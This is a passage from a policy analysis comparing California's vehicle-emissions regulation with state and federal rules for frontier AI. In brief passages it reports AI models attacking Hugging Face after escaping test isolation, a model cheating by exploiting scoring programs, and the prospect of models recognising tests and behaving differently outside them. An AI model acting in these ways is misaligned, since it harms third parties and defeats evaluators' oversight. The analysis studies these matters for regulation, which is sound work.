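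Under a federal floor, someone must decide whether each state law is stronger or weaker than the federal one, and reports of Trahan's outline do not specify who. If a federal act required companies to report incidents within five days, it would preempt California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. The comparison would be harder if a state required reports within 24 hours but only for deaths, while the federal act also covered near misses, because the state law would be stricter about time and looser about scope. Congress faced the same problem with exhaust limits, and since 1977 has let California judge its standards as a package. A federal AI bill that gave states this freedom would protect more state laws. If judges had to compare the laws clause by clause instead, companies would have a reason to sue over each deadline and definition.

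Schruers objects that the industry wants one national approach, which a floor does not provide. Butler answered at the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States would then have less reason to add their own, and the courts could deal with any direct conflicts.

### Four ways to divide the power

The table compares the four designs as they apply to the subject each one covers.

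| Design | Example | Who may be stricter than federal law | How many standards can exist | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Clause removed from the 2025 budget bill | No state, and there is no federal standard to exceed | None aimed at AI | Congress, in advance, for five or ten years |
| Ceiling | FRONTIER Act as introduced | No state | One | Congress and the Commerce Department; courts settle which state laws are covered |
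| Floor | Trahan's outline of November 2026 | Every state | Up to 51 | Each state, subject to a ruling on whether its law is more protective |
| Waiver | Sections 209 and 177 for cars | California, and states that copy it exactly | Two | California writes the rule, EPA may refuse on three grounds, other states choose |

An AI company would prefer a federal ceiling, which bars stricter state rules, to a federal floor, which allows them, unless the federal standard were so strict that no state wanted to exceed it. A state that distrusts the current administration should prefer the floor. The waiver is a middle option because it lets one state set stricter rules while limiting the burden on industry.

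### Proposals for an AI waiver

Hung proposes something like this middle course. He criticizes the moratorium partly because it has no waiver process. He would instead have Congress set baselines and a body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology coordinate technical standards. Any state could apply for a waiver to try different safeguards for a limited time, under federal review, and the results would inform later national policy. He models this on Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes that states run under federal rules, rather than on the car waiver. His examples are discrimination in hiring and bias in predictive policing, where the harm falls on identifiable people in a particular place.

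Medicaid waivers work because the federal government pays much of the bill and can attach conditions to the money. It pays for nothing comparable in AI regulation. A waiver system would also require a federal ban on state AI rules, so states that can now legislate freely would lose that power and have to ask a federal agency to return part of it. The agency's answer might change with each president. Supporters of state laws have little reason to want this unless the alternative is preemption with no exceptions.

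Congress would also have to decide which states qualify for a waiver. In 1966 California was the only state with final exhaust standards, so a cut-off date could single it out without naming it. For frontier AI, a cut-off of 1 December 2025 would admit only California, while one a month later would also admit New York, whose governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Excluded states would object, as Ohio did over car rules, that Congress was treating them unequally. The D.C. Circuit rejected Ohio's argument, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

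The greater difficulty is that the dangers SB 53 addresses are not local. Congress gave California its exception partly because Los Angeles had the worst smog in the country, and the state had to spend years arguing that the same exception covered carbon dioxide. Californians are in no more danger than anyone else from an engineered disease or an attack on the power grid. Some defenders of state AI laws concede the point. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. Bullock writes that the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, but he does not think this justifies displacing state laws before the federal government has acted.

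California does have a different kind of local claim, because many AI companies are based there. When EPA refused the greenhouse-gas waiver in 2008, it asked whether conditions in the state caused the problem, and on that test California's case is stronger for AI than it was for carbon dioxide. But a company can move its offices and train its models in another state, whereas the geography that contributes to Los Angeles's smog is fixed. The companies' presence justifies California in regulating them as businesses within its borders, which it may already do without a waiver, but it doesn't justify making Texas choose between a federal standard and a Californian one.

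The other justification from 1967 was that the whole country would learn from California's experiments. That argument depends on whether the state can test AI models and write technical rules at least as well as the federal government can, not on where the harm occurs.

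## Which conditions carry over to frontier AI

California's skill at testing cars was one of several advantages behind CARB's influence. Scholars have proposed general conditions that let one jurisdiction's rules spread. Cars and frontier AI can be compared on each of these conditions, and on a few more that the car cases suggest.

### Two accounts of how rules spread

David Vogel, a political scientist at Berkeley, introduced the idea of the California effect in 1995. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2010) sets out the steps of his argument. When a large, rich market adopts a strict limit for a product, foreign manufacturers redesign the product to keep selling there. They then save money by selling the same design at home. They also come to favor the strict limit at home, because it raises costs for local rivals that never exported.

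In the 1980s, German carmakers already built cars for the United States, whose emissions limits were stricter than Europe's, so they had reason to support their government when it pressed for tighter European limits. Perkins and Neumayer found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict limits tended to have stricter limits of their own, though this correlation does not show that exporters' lobbying was the cause.

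Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, looked more broadly at states' pollution-control costs from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. This finding counts less against Vogel because his argument is about product design, and much of that money is spent on factories. A factory in Ohio can sell its goods to Californians however much it pollutes.

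Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). In a later interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, listed five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet:

1. It has a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
2. It has regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the skill and powers to turn market size into influence.
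3. It has the political will to write strict rules.
4. Its rules apply to something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, while capital can go elsewhere.
5. Companies find it in their interest to behave the same way everywhere. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Anu Bradford thinks Vogel's theory was right about market size and economies of scale but left out regulatory capacity and whether the regulated activity can move to another jurisdiction. It also missed legal, technical and reputational reasons for companies to follow one standard everywhere. For example, two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, and a company may not want to tell some customers that it protects them less than others.

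Neither theory covers everything that helped CARB. For example, both assume that a regulator can tell whether a product complies, which was never in much doubt for a car tested on rollers.

### Market size and the strictest rule

Mary Nichols, then CARB's chair, told Yale Environment 360 (2012) that California bought about 10 percent of the country's new cars but influenced their design more than that share would suggest. Much of that influence came from the states that copied its rules, since carmakers usually offered a national deal when more states were about to join.

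California's share of the national economy, which Brookings put at 14.5 percent in 2024, is a rough guide to how much AI developers depend on its market. Developers sell worldwide, so the state's share of their revenue is probably smaller, but the main American ones would find it very hard to give up their customers there. The California market matters much less to DeepSeek, which gives its models away for others to run. With few sales at stake, it has little incentive to comply with even a strict rule.

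California meets the strictness condition less well for AI than it did for cars. Its car limits were usually the strictest, so a car that met them could be sold in every state. SB 53 is weaker in some respects than other states' laws, since Illinois requires audits and New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and allows fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide revenue. Under Bradford's theory, a company that wants one compliance programme for all its markets would design it around the strictest rules, those of the EU and Illinois, and California's would add little.

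In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's conditions to the proposed AI Act and judged that parts of it would likely change products and laws outside the EU. They also mentioned that Californian rules might shape federal ones. A state rule can do so without being the strictest if Congress finds it convenient to copy, as the drafters of this year's federal bills did.

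### One product or several

The best measurement of how far a car rule spreads to other countries through shared designs comes from Japan. In 2009 the government began paying buyers roughly $700 to $1,500 if they chose a new car that beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. In *Global Policy Spillovers*, Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) tested whether the subsidy changed cars in the United States. They compared models that Japanese companies sold in both countries with models they sold only in America. The fuel economy of the two groups had followed parallel trends before the subsidy.

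The subsidy improved the fuel economy of the affected models by about 25 percent in Japan and 8.65 percent in the United States, so roughly a third of the gain carried over to the United States even though no American rule required it. The effect came mainly from cars built in one place and shipped to both markets. American companies sold almost no cars in Japan, so they had no reason to redesign theirs.

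A partial effect like this can still be large in total. Americans buy more cars than the Japanese and drive them further, so Ito and colleagues estimate that the worldwide cut in carbon dioxide was four to five times the cut in Japan. But the policy was a subsidy, which a company could ignore, so the result does not transfer directly to a mandatory limit. California's own record is a better guide there, and it is mixed. For years carmakers built cleaner cars for California than for everyone else.

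An AI developer seems to have less choice than a carmaker, because it trains one model and serves every market with it. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that the timing of a required change matters. If a company must change something fundamental early in development, selling a different version elsewhere means maintaining two versions from then on, so it will often prefer to sell the compliant one everywhere. If the change comes late, separate versions are cheap.

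If California required developers to remove detailed instructions for making pathogens from their training data, they would have to comply before starting an expensive training run, and users in Texas and France would get the same model. If the state instead required a filter that blocks answers about pathogens, developers could apply it only to accounts in California. They might use the filter everywhere for simplicity or to protect their reputations, but the technology wouldn't require it.

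Some companies have also withheld a service from one place entirely. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to it, then restored it with privacy changes, some of them only for Europeans. In August 2025 the social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi rather than comply with the state's age-check law. Mississippi has about 3 million people and California about 39 million, so withdrawing from a small state costs a company less. In June 2024 Brookings cited Anthropic's limited business in the EU as a warning, but Anthropic had opened its Claude chatbot to EU users the month before, so it had only delayed the service there.

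Separating users can also be difficult. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, the company withdrew the model from the public. This suggests that a sudden restriction on some users may affect all of them. A developer might still be able to isolate California, since sorting people by state is easier than sorting them by nationality, and Anthropic had little time.

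SB 53 mostly avoids the problem of companies complying only in California, because its duties concern documents. A framework that OpenAI publishes for California is readable in Ohio the same day, and its promises apply to the company's models wherever people use them. Disclosure rules are therefore the easiest to spread, but they also require the least change to the product. The strongest case for indivisibility is the training run, and California has not written rules on how models are trained.

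### Permission to sell

CARB can keep a car off the market until its maker answers the agency's questions, as it did with Volkswagen. California has no such power over AI models, and its attorney general can act only after a model is released.

Recalls carry over less well to models whose developers publish the weights. CARB can order a recall, and Volkswagen bought back hundreds of thousands of cars. Nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied, so a check after release comes too late to limit who has the model. If a model stays on its developer's servers, the company can change the safeguards or shut down access within hours, so a court order could have much the same effect as a recall.

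Copying the Executive Order system would still miss part of the danger, because an AI model, unlike a car, can do harm before it is offered for sale. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test. A permit for AI would have to apply before a company used a model internally, or even before it trained one, which would involve officials in the company's research. Even SB 1047 gave no official the power to block a model in advance.

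### An industry at home

In 1967 the carmakers that would pay for California's standards had most of their plants, workers and representatives in Congress outside the state. In an interview for *Why California Goes Its Own Way on the Environment* (Fox, 2018), Vogel said the carmakers had put up with one state's rules until New York began to talk about writing its own. John Dingell, whose Michigan district included Ford, then led the opposition in Congress to California's exemption. California's members of Congress from both parties supported it, as did Governor Ronald Reagan. Robert Kennedy advised the state's senators to present it as a matter of states' rights to attract Southern Democrats.

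California politicians could easily vote for vehicle emissions rules because the state's residents got cleaner air, while much of the cost fell on companies in Michigan and their customers. Local businesses supported the rules too. David Vogel's "California Greenin'" (2018), a short summary of his book on the state's environmental history, names three causes of California's leadership: active citizens, support from businesses that gained from regulation, and a capable bureaucracy. Its example of business support is the Los Angeles property industry, which wanted less smog.

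Many AI developers are constituents of California's politicians. Brookings counted 32 of *Forbes*'s top 50 AI companies in the state in 2024. When the legislature debated SB 1047 that summer, some of the state's Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, joined the industry in opposing it, so there was no united front like the one in 1967. Newsom later vetoed the bill. A law that costs a local industry money has to survive lobbying in Sacramento, where the car companies were comparatively weak.

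California also has powers over AI developers that it never had over carmakers, because of where the developers are based. Volkswagen's engineers designed their software in Germany, and CARB spent more than a year getting answers from them. OpenAI's offices, many of its records and the engineers who ran the July tests are in or near San Francisco, where California can subpoena them. California employment law also covers whistleblowers there.

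The companies can respond by threatening to leave. Moving the head office would not free them from rules on sales, but SB 53 applies to companies that train models, and training can move elsewhere, which is the problem Bradford's fourth condition addresses. Data centres can be anywhere, and many are already in Texas and other states with cheaper power. Researchers are harder to move, since they can quit and join a nearby competitor. A company therefore seems unlikely to leave California entirely over a law as light as SB 53. Putting the next office or data centre elsewhere is easier to do and harder for legislators to ignore, and it would reduce the state's tax revenue.

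Some companies benefit from regulation, as the property developers did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one meant little new work for it and removed an advantage from rivals that published nothing, much as stricter European limits suited German exporters. Auditing firms also stand to gain from state recognition. These allies have narrower interests than those of the 1950s. Property owners in Los Angeles wanted the smog gone, whereas an AI developer that already meets a requirement wants others to meet it too and may not support anything further.

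### What a test can establish

CARB and a carmaker can run the same car through the same driving schedule and get nearly the same emissions reading. Even the West Virginia engineers' portable analyser gave readings fairly close to those from CARB's equipment.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces one of the most widely used measures of what AI models can do on their own. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In estimates published in June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

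The highest of these estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, though all of them describe one model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap comes from how evaluators count runs in which the model gets the right answer by exploiting the scoring program, a question that engineers never face with a car. Such a run fails the task, but it also shows a skill that a safety regulator would want to know about. Counting these runs as failures lowers the estimate, and counting them as successes raises it. If California had set a ceiling of 40 hours for some category of model, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been legal or illegal depending on a scoring choice on which reasonable people differ.

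Even a precise time horizon would be unsuitable for setting a limit, because no one has a formula that converts hours of autonomous work into a probability of mass casualties. A model could have a long time horizon on software tasks and provide no useful information about viruses. Companies also run narrower tests, such as whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. These measure something closer to the harm, but someone still has to judge how much help is too much.

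Models may also notice that someone is testing them. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the gap has probably narrowed.

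The study measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently during one. A model that did both would pass in the laboratory and misbehave outside, as Volkswagen's cars did. Volkswagen's supervisors approved the software and knew what it did, but a developer might train such behaviour into a model unintentionally and know no more about it than the regulator. The company would then have no secret to reveal under pressure like CARB's. CARB's testing method would still be a useful precedent. Its engineers repeated the middle of the driving schedule until it no longer looked like a test. Testers of AI models can likewise build tasks that resemble ordinary use, or study records of real use, though it is harder to remove every sign of a test from a written task than from a drive on laboratory rollers.

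*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, cited "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" as a reason to draw on many kinds of evidence, and recommended policies that would generate more. That is a sensible place to start, and smog measurement also began crudely. But the reports that SB 53 collects will only help to build a science of AI evaluation if someone in government analyses them.

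### Harm and remedy

Smog stung people's eyes, so they didn't need an expert to know something was wrong. It was also local, and chemists eventually traced it to its sources. Vogel told Fox that an unusually large share of Los Angeles's pollution came from cars. In *Book Review*, Evans summarises the view in Vogel's book that citizens and businesses push for reform when they can see what they stand to gain.

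Catastrophic risk from AI has none of these features so far. No incident has come near SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, and Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about how probable such harm is. Surveys show public unease without a clear focus. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that the working group cites, 48 percent said they were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent said they were optimistic or excited. Respondents' concerns included jobs and national security, so the worried group is not a constituency for SB 53 in the way that people whose eyes streamed from smog were a constituency for exhaust controls.

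The attack on Hugging Face is the closest AI parallel to smog. It was visible, people traced it to particular models, and it led to a lawsuit within four months. But it did no known physical harm and had nothing to do with California's geography. Tracing it also depended on the models running on their developer's systems, where the company kept records. If someone plans an attack with a freely downloaded model, there may be no records.

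The greenhouse-gas rules partly answer this objection. Carbon dioxide is invisible and global, yet California legislated against it in 2002. Evans explains this using another part of Vogel's argument, that Californians had watched the state reduce smog and so trusted it with a harder problem. On this account, the order matters because CARB earned its reputation on a harm people could see before taking on one they could not, whereas with frontier AI the state is starting with the invisible harm.

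The comparison is closer on remedies than it may seem, since California had no working exhaust devices in 1959 and AI developers already have several kinds of control. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, restrict who may use the strongest capabilities, and confine models under test to isolated computers, though the isolation failed in July. But nobody can say how much any of these controls reduces the chance of a catastrophe, whereas the first exhaust limits had a calculated target.

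Learning by trial also suits frontier AI less well than it suited smog. Smog returned every autumn, so a weak standard meant some more bad air and the board could then tighten it, the kind of mistake that Judge Leventhal thought tolerable in 1973. The harms in SB 53 are single events that regulators would want to prevent the first time. This is a reason for stricter precautions than the car analogy would support, but the lack of evidence makes it hard to say which ones.

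### Years and months

Carmakers settle designs years before production, and the law allows for this. CARB gave them four years' notice of its low-emission programme. Federal approval also takes time. CARB requested a waiver for its low-nitrogen-oxide truck rule ten months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and EPA published its approval after OpenAI had released GPT-4 and several successors.

Frontier AI developers typically release new models only months apart. According to the working group, the most capable models in March 2025 included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Fifteen months later, METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. If CARB's staff had started a rule on the March 2025 models and followed their usual procedure, those models could easily have gone out of use before the staff finished.

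Thresholds also become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, collects the evidence on SB 1047's combined test of 10^26 training operations and $100 million in training costs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, projected in 2024 that the cost of a training run of that size would fall from about $155 million to $31 million by 2029. By early 2025 Anthropic had reportedly trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars, although that figure is second-hand. As costs fell, the $100 million minimum would have exempted more and more models that met the compute threshold.

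SB 53 sets no minimum training cost, so cheaper computing brings more companies under it. But with better training methods, a model can become dangerous using fewer than 10^26 operations, the law's threshold, and so fall outside it. An early version of SB 1047 dealt with this by covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the threshold. The sponsors dropped the clause in 2024 under pressure from the industry. It would have been hard to apply anyway, because it assumed a reliable way to compare performance, and the METR figures suggest how much dispute such comparisons would cause.

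The fast pace of AI development is only partly an obstacle to state regulation. CARB gives carmakers years of notice because they have to buy tooling and sign contracts with suppliers. AI developers can add a filter or tighten access in days, so the state would need to give them far less notice. Disclosure duties also stay current because they apply to each new model, whatever it can do, and the companies supply the content. If the state set its own limits, it would need to revise them often.

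### Who would do the checking

CARB had nearly 2,000 employees in 2024 and a budget of about $1 billion, covering all its work and not only cars. The state offices that handle AI mainly do other work, such as disaster response and state administration. The student note on SB 1047 uses early steamboat and food laws to argue that regulation of a new technology succeeds only with technical expertise, centralised oversight and a way to adapt. California has divided AI oversight among four offices, and the legislature chose none of them for its knowledge of AI.

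The Department of Technology, which is to advise on SB 53's thresholds, has done similar work before. A 2023 law required it to list all high-risk automated systems that state agencies use to make or assist decisions about people. Siegel Singh (2026), in *"Going Back to Cali" for AI Governance Lessons*, reports that the state gathered this information through two rounds of emails to agency officials. The state then published a statement that no agency used such a system.

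Siegel Singh, who writes for the Federation of American Scientists, found several candidates for high-risk systems by searching the web. Some are weak, such as a chatbot that answers students' questions about financial aid. Stronger candidates include a commercial algorithm that the unemployment insurance programme uses to score how likely each applicant is to be committing fraud, and automated document processing that the state health insurance exchange uses to help judge eligibility. The department may have read the legal definition narrowly. Even so, a regulator that learns about its own government's systems by email would struggle to question OpenAI about a training run.

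California has people who could do this work. The working group drew its leaders and writers largely from Stanford and Berkeley, as the state once drew on Caltech for Haagen-Smit. Siegel Singh notes that layoffs in the federal government and at technology companies have put experienced staff on the market, and that a revised state fellowship will place AI specialists in agencies and the legislature. But fellows usually leave after a year or two, and CARB knew which of Volkswagen's explanations to doubt because its engineers had stayed. Pay is also a bigger obstacle than it was for CARB, because the best AI researchers can earn many times a state salary at nearby companies.

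Outside auditors could supply some of what the state lacks. Under SB 813 and AB 1405, California will recognise and register them, and some already have the skills. But each organisation that applies under SB 813 proposes its own methods, so two auditors' results for the same model might not be comparable. The audited company also chooses and pays the auditor. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them and assign them to audits, so companies would no longer choose their own. CARB used outside experts well in 1995, when its battery panel contradicted both the agency and its rule, but CARB appointed the panel and had staff who could judge its report.

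The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements with developers. It also ran the hijacking tests on DeepSeek's models. It could give California a common set of methods, and perhaps results, but it has no duty to provide either. It also answers to the Commerce Department, under a president who wants fewer state AI laws. When CARB borrowed EPA's analysis for its diesel rules, it could already have produced its own.

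### The conditions side by side

In the table, the marks for cars describe California's smog standards at their strongest, roughly from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. The greenhouse-gas and electric-car rules would score lower on several rows. The marks for AI describe SB 53 and the related laws as they stood in December 2026.

| Condition | Cars | Frontier AI | Reason for the AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|
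| Market too large to leave | Present | Present | The main American developers have customers, offices and staff in the state |
| Strictest rule available | Present | Absent | Illinois, New York and the EU each ask for more in some respect |
| Target that cannot move | Present | Partly present | Customers stay, but companies can train models elsewhere |
| Product that companies cannot split by market | Partly present | Partly present | One training run serves every market, but companies can filter or withhold access by state |
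| Control of sale | Present | Absent | No official has to approve a model before release |
| Costs that fall mostly outside the state | Present | Absent | Many of the regulated companies are Californian employers with influence in Sacramento |
| Legal reach over people and records | Partly present | Present | Several leading developers work in the state and must answer its subpoenas |
| Business allies | Present | Partly present | Some developers and auditors gain from the rules, but their interest is narrow |
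| Reliable test | Present | Absent | Estimates for one model can differ by a factor of 24 or more |
| Visible, local and attributable harm | Present | Absent | No catastrophe has happened, and one would not be confined to California |
| Working remedy | Present | Partly present | Safeguards exist, but no one can say how much they reduce the risk |
| Time to write and revise rules | Present | Absent | New models arrive faster than an agency can finish a technical rule |
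| Expert regulator | Present | Partly present | Universities and outside testers have the skills, but the responsible offices have few of them |
| Federal authorization | Present | Absent | Congress has passed no ban on state AI laws for a waiver to lift |
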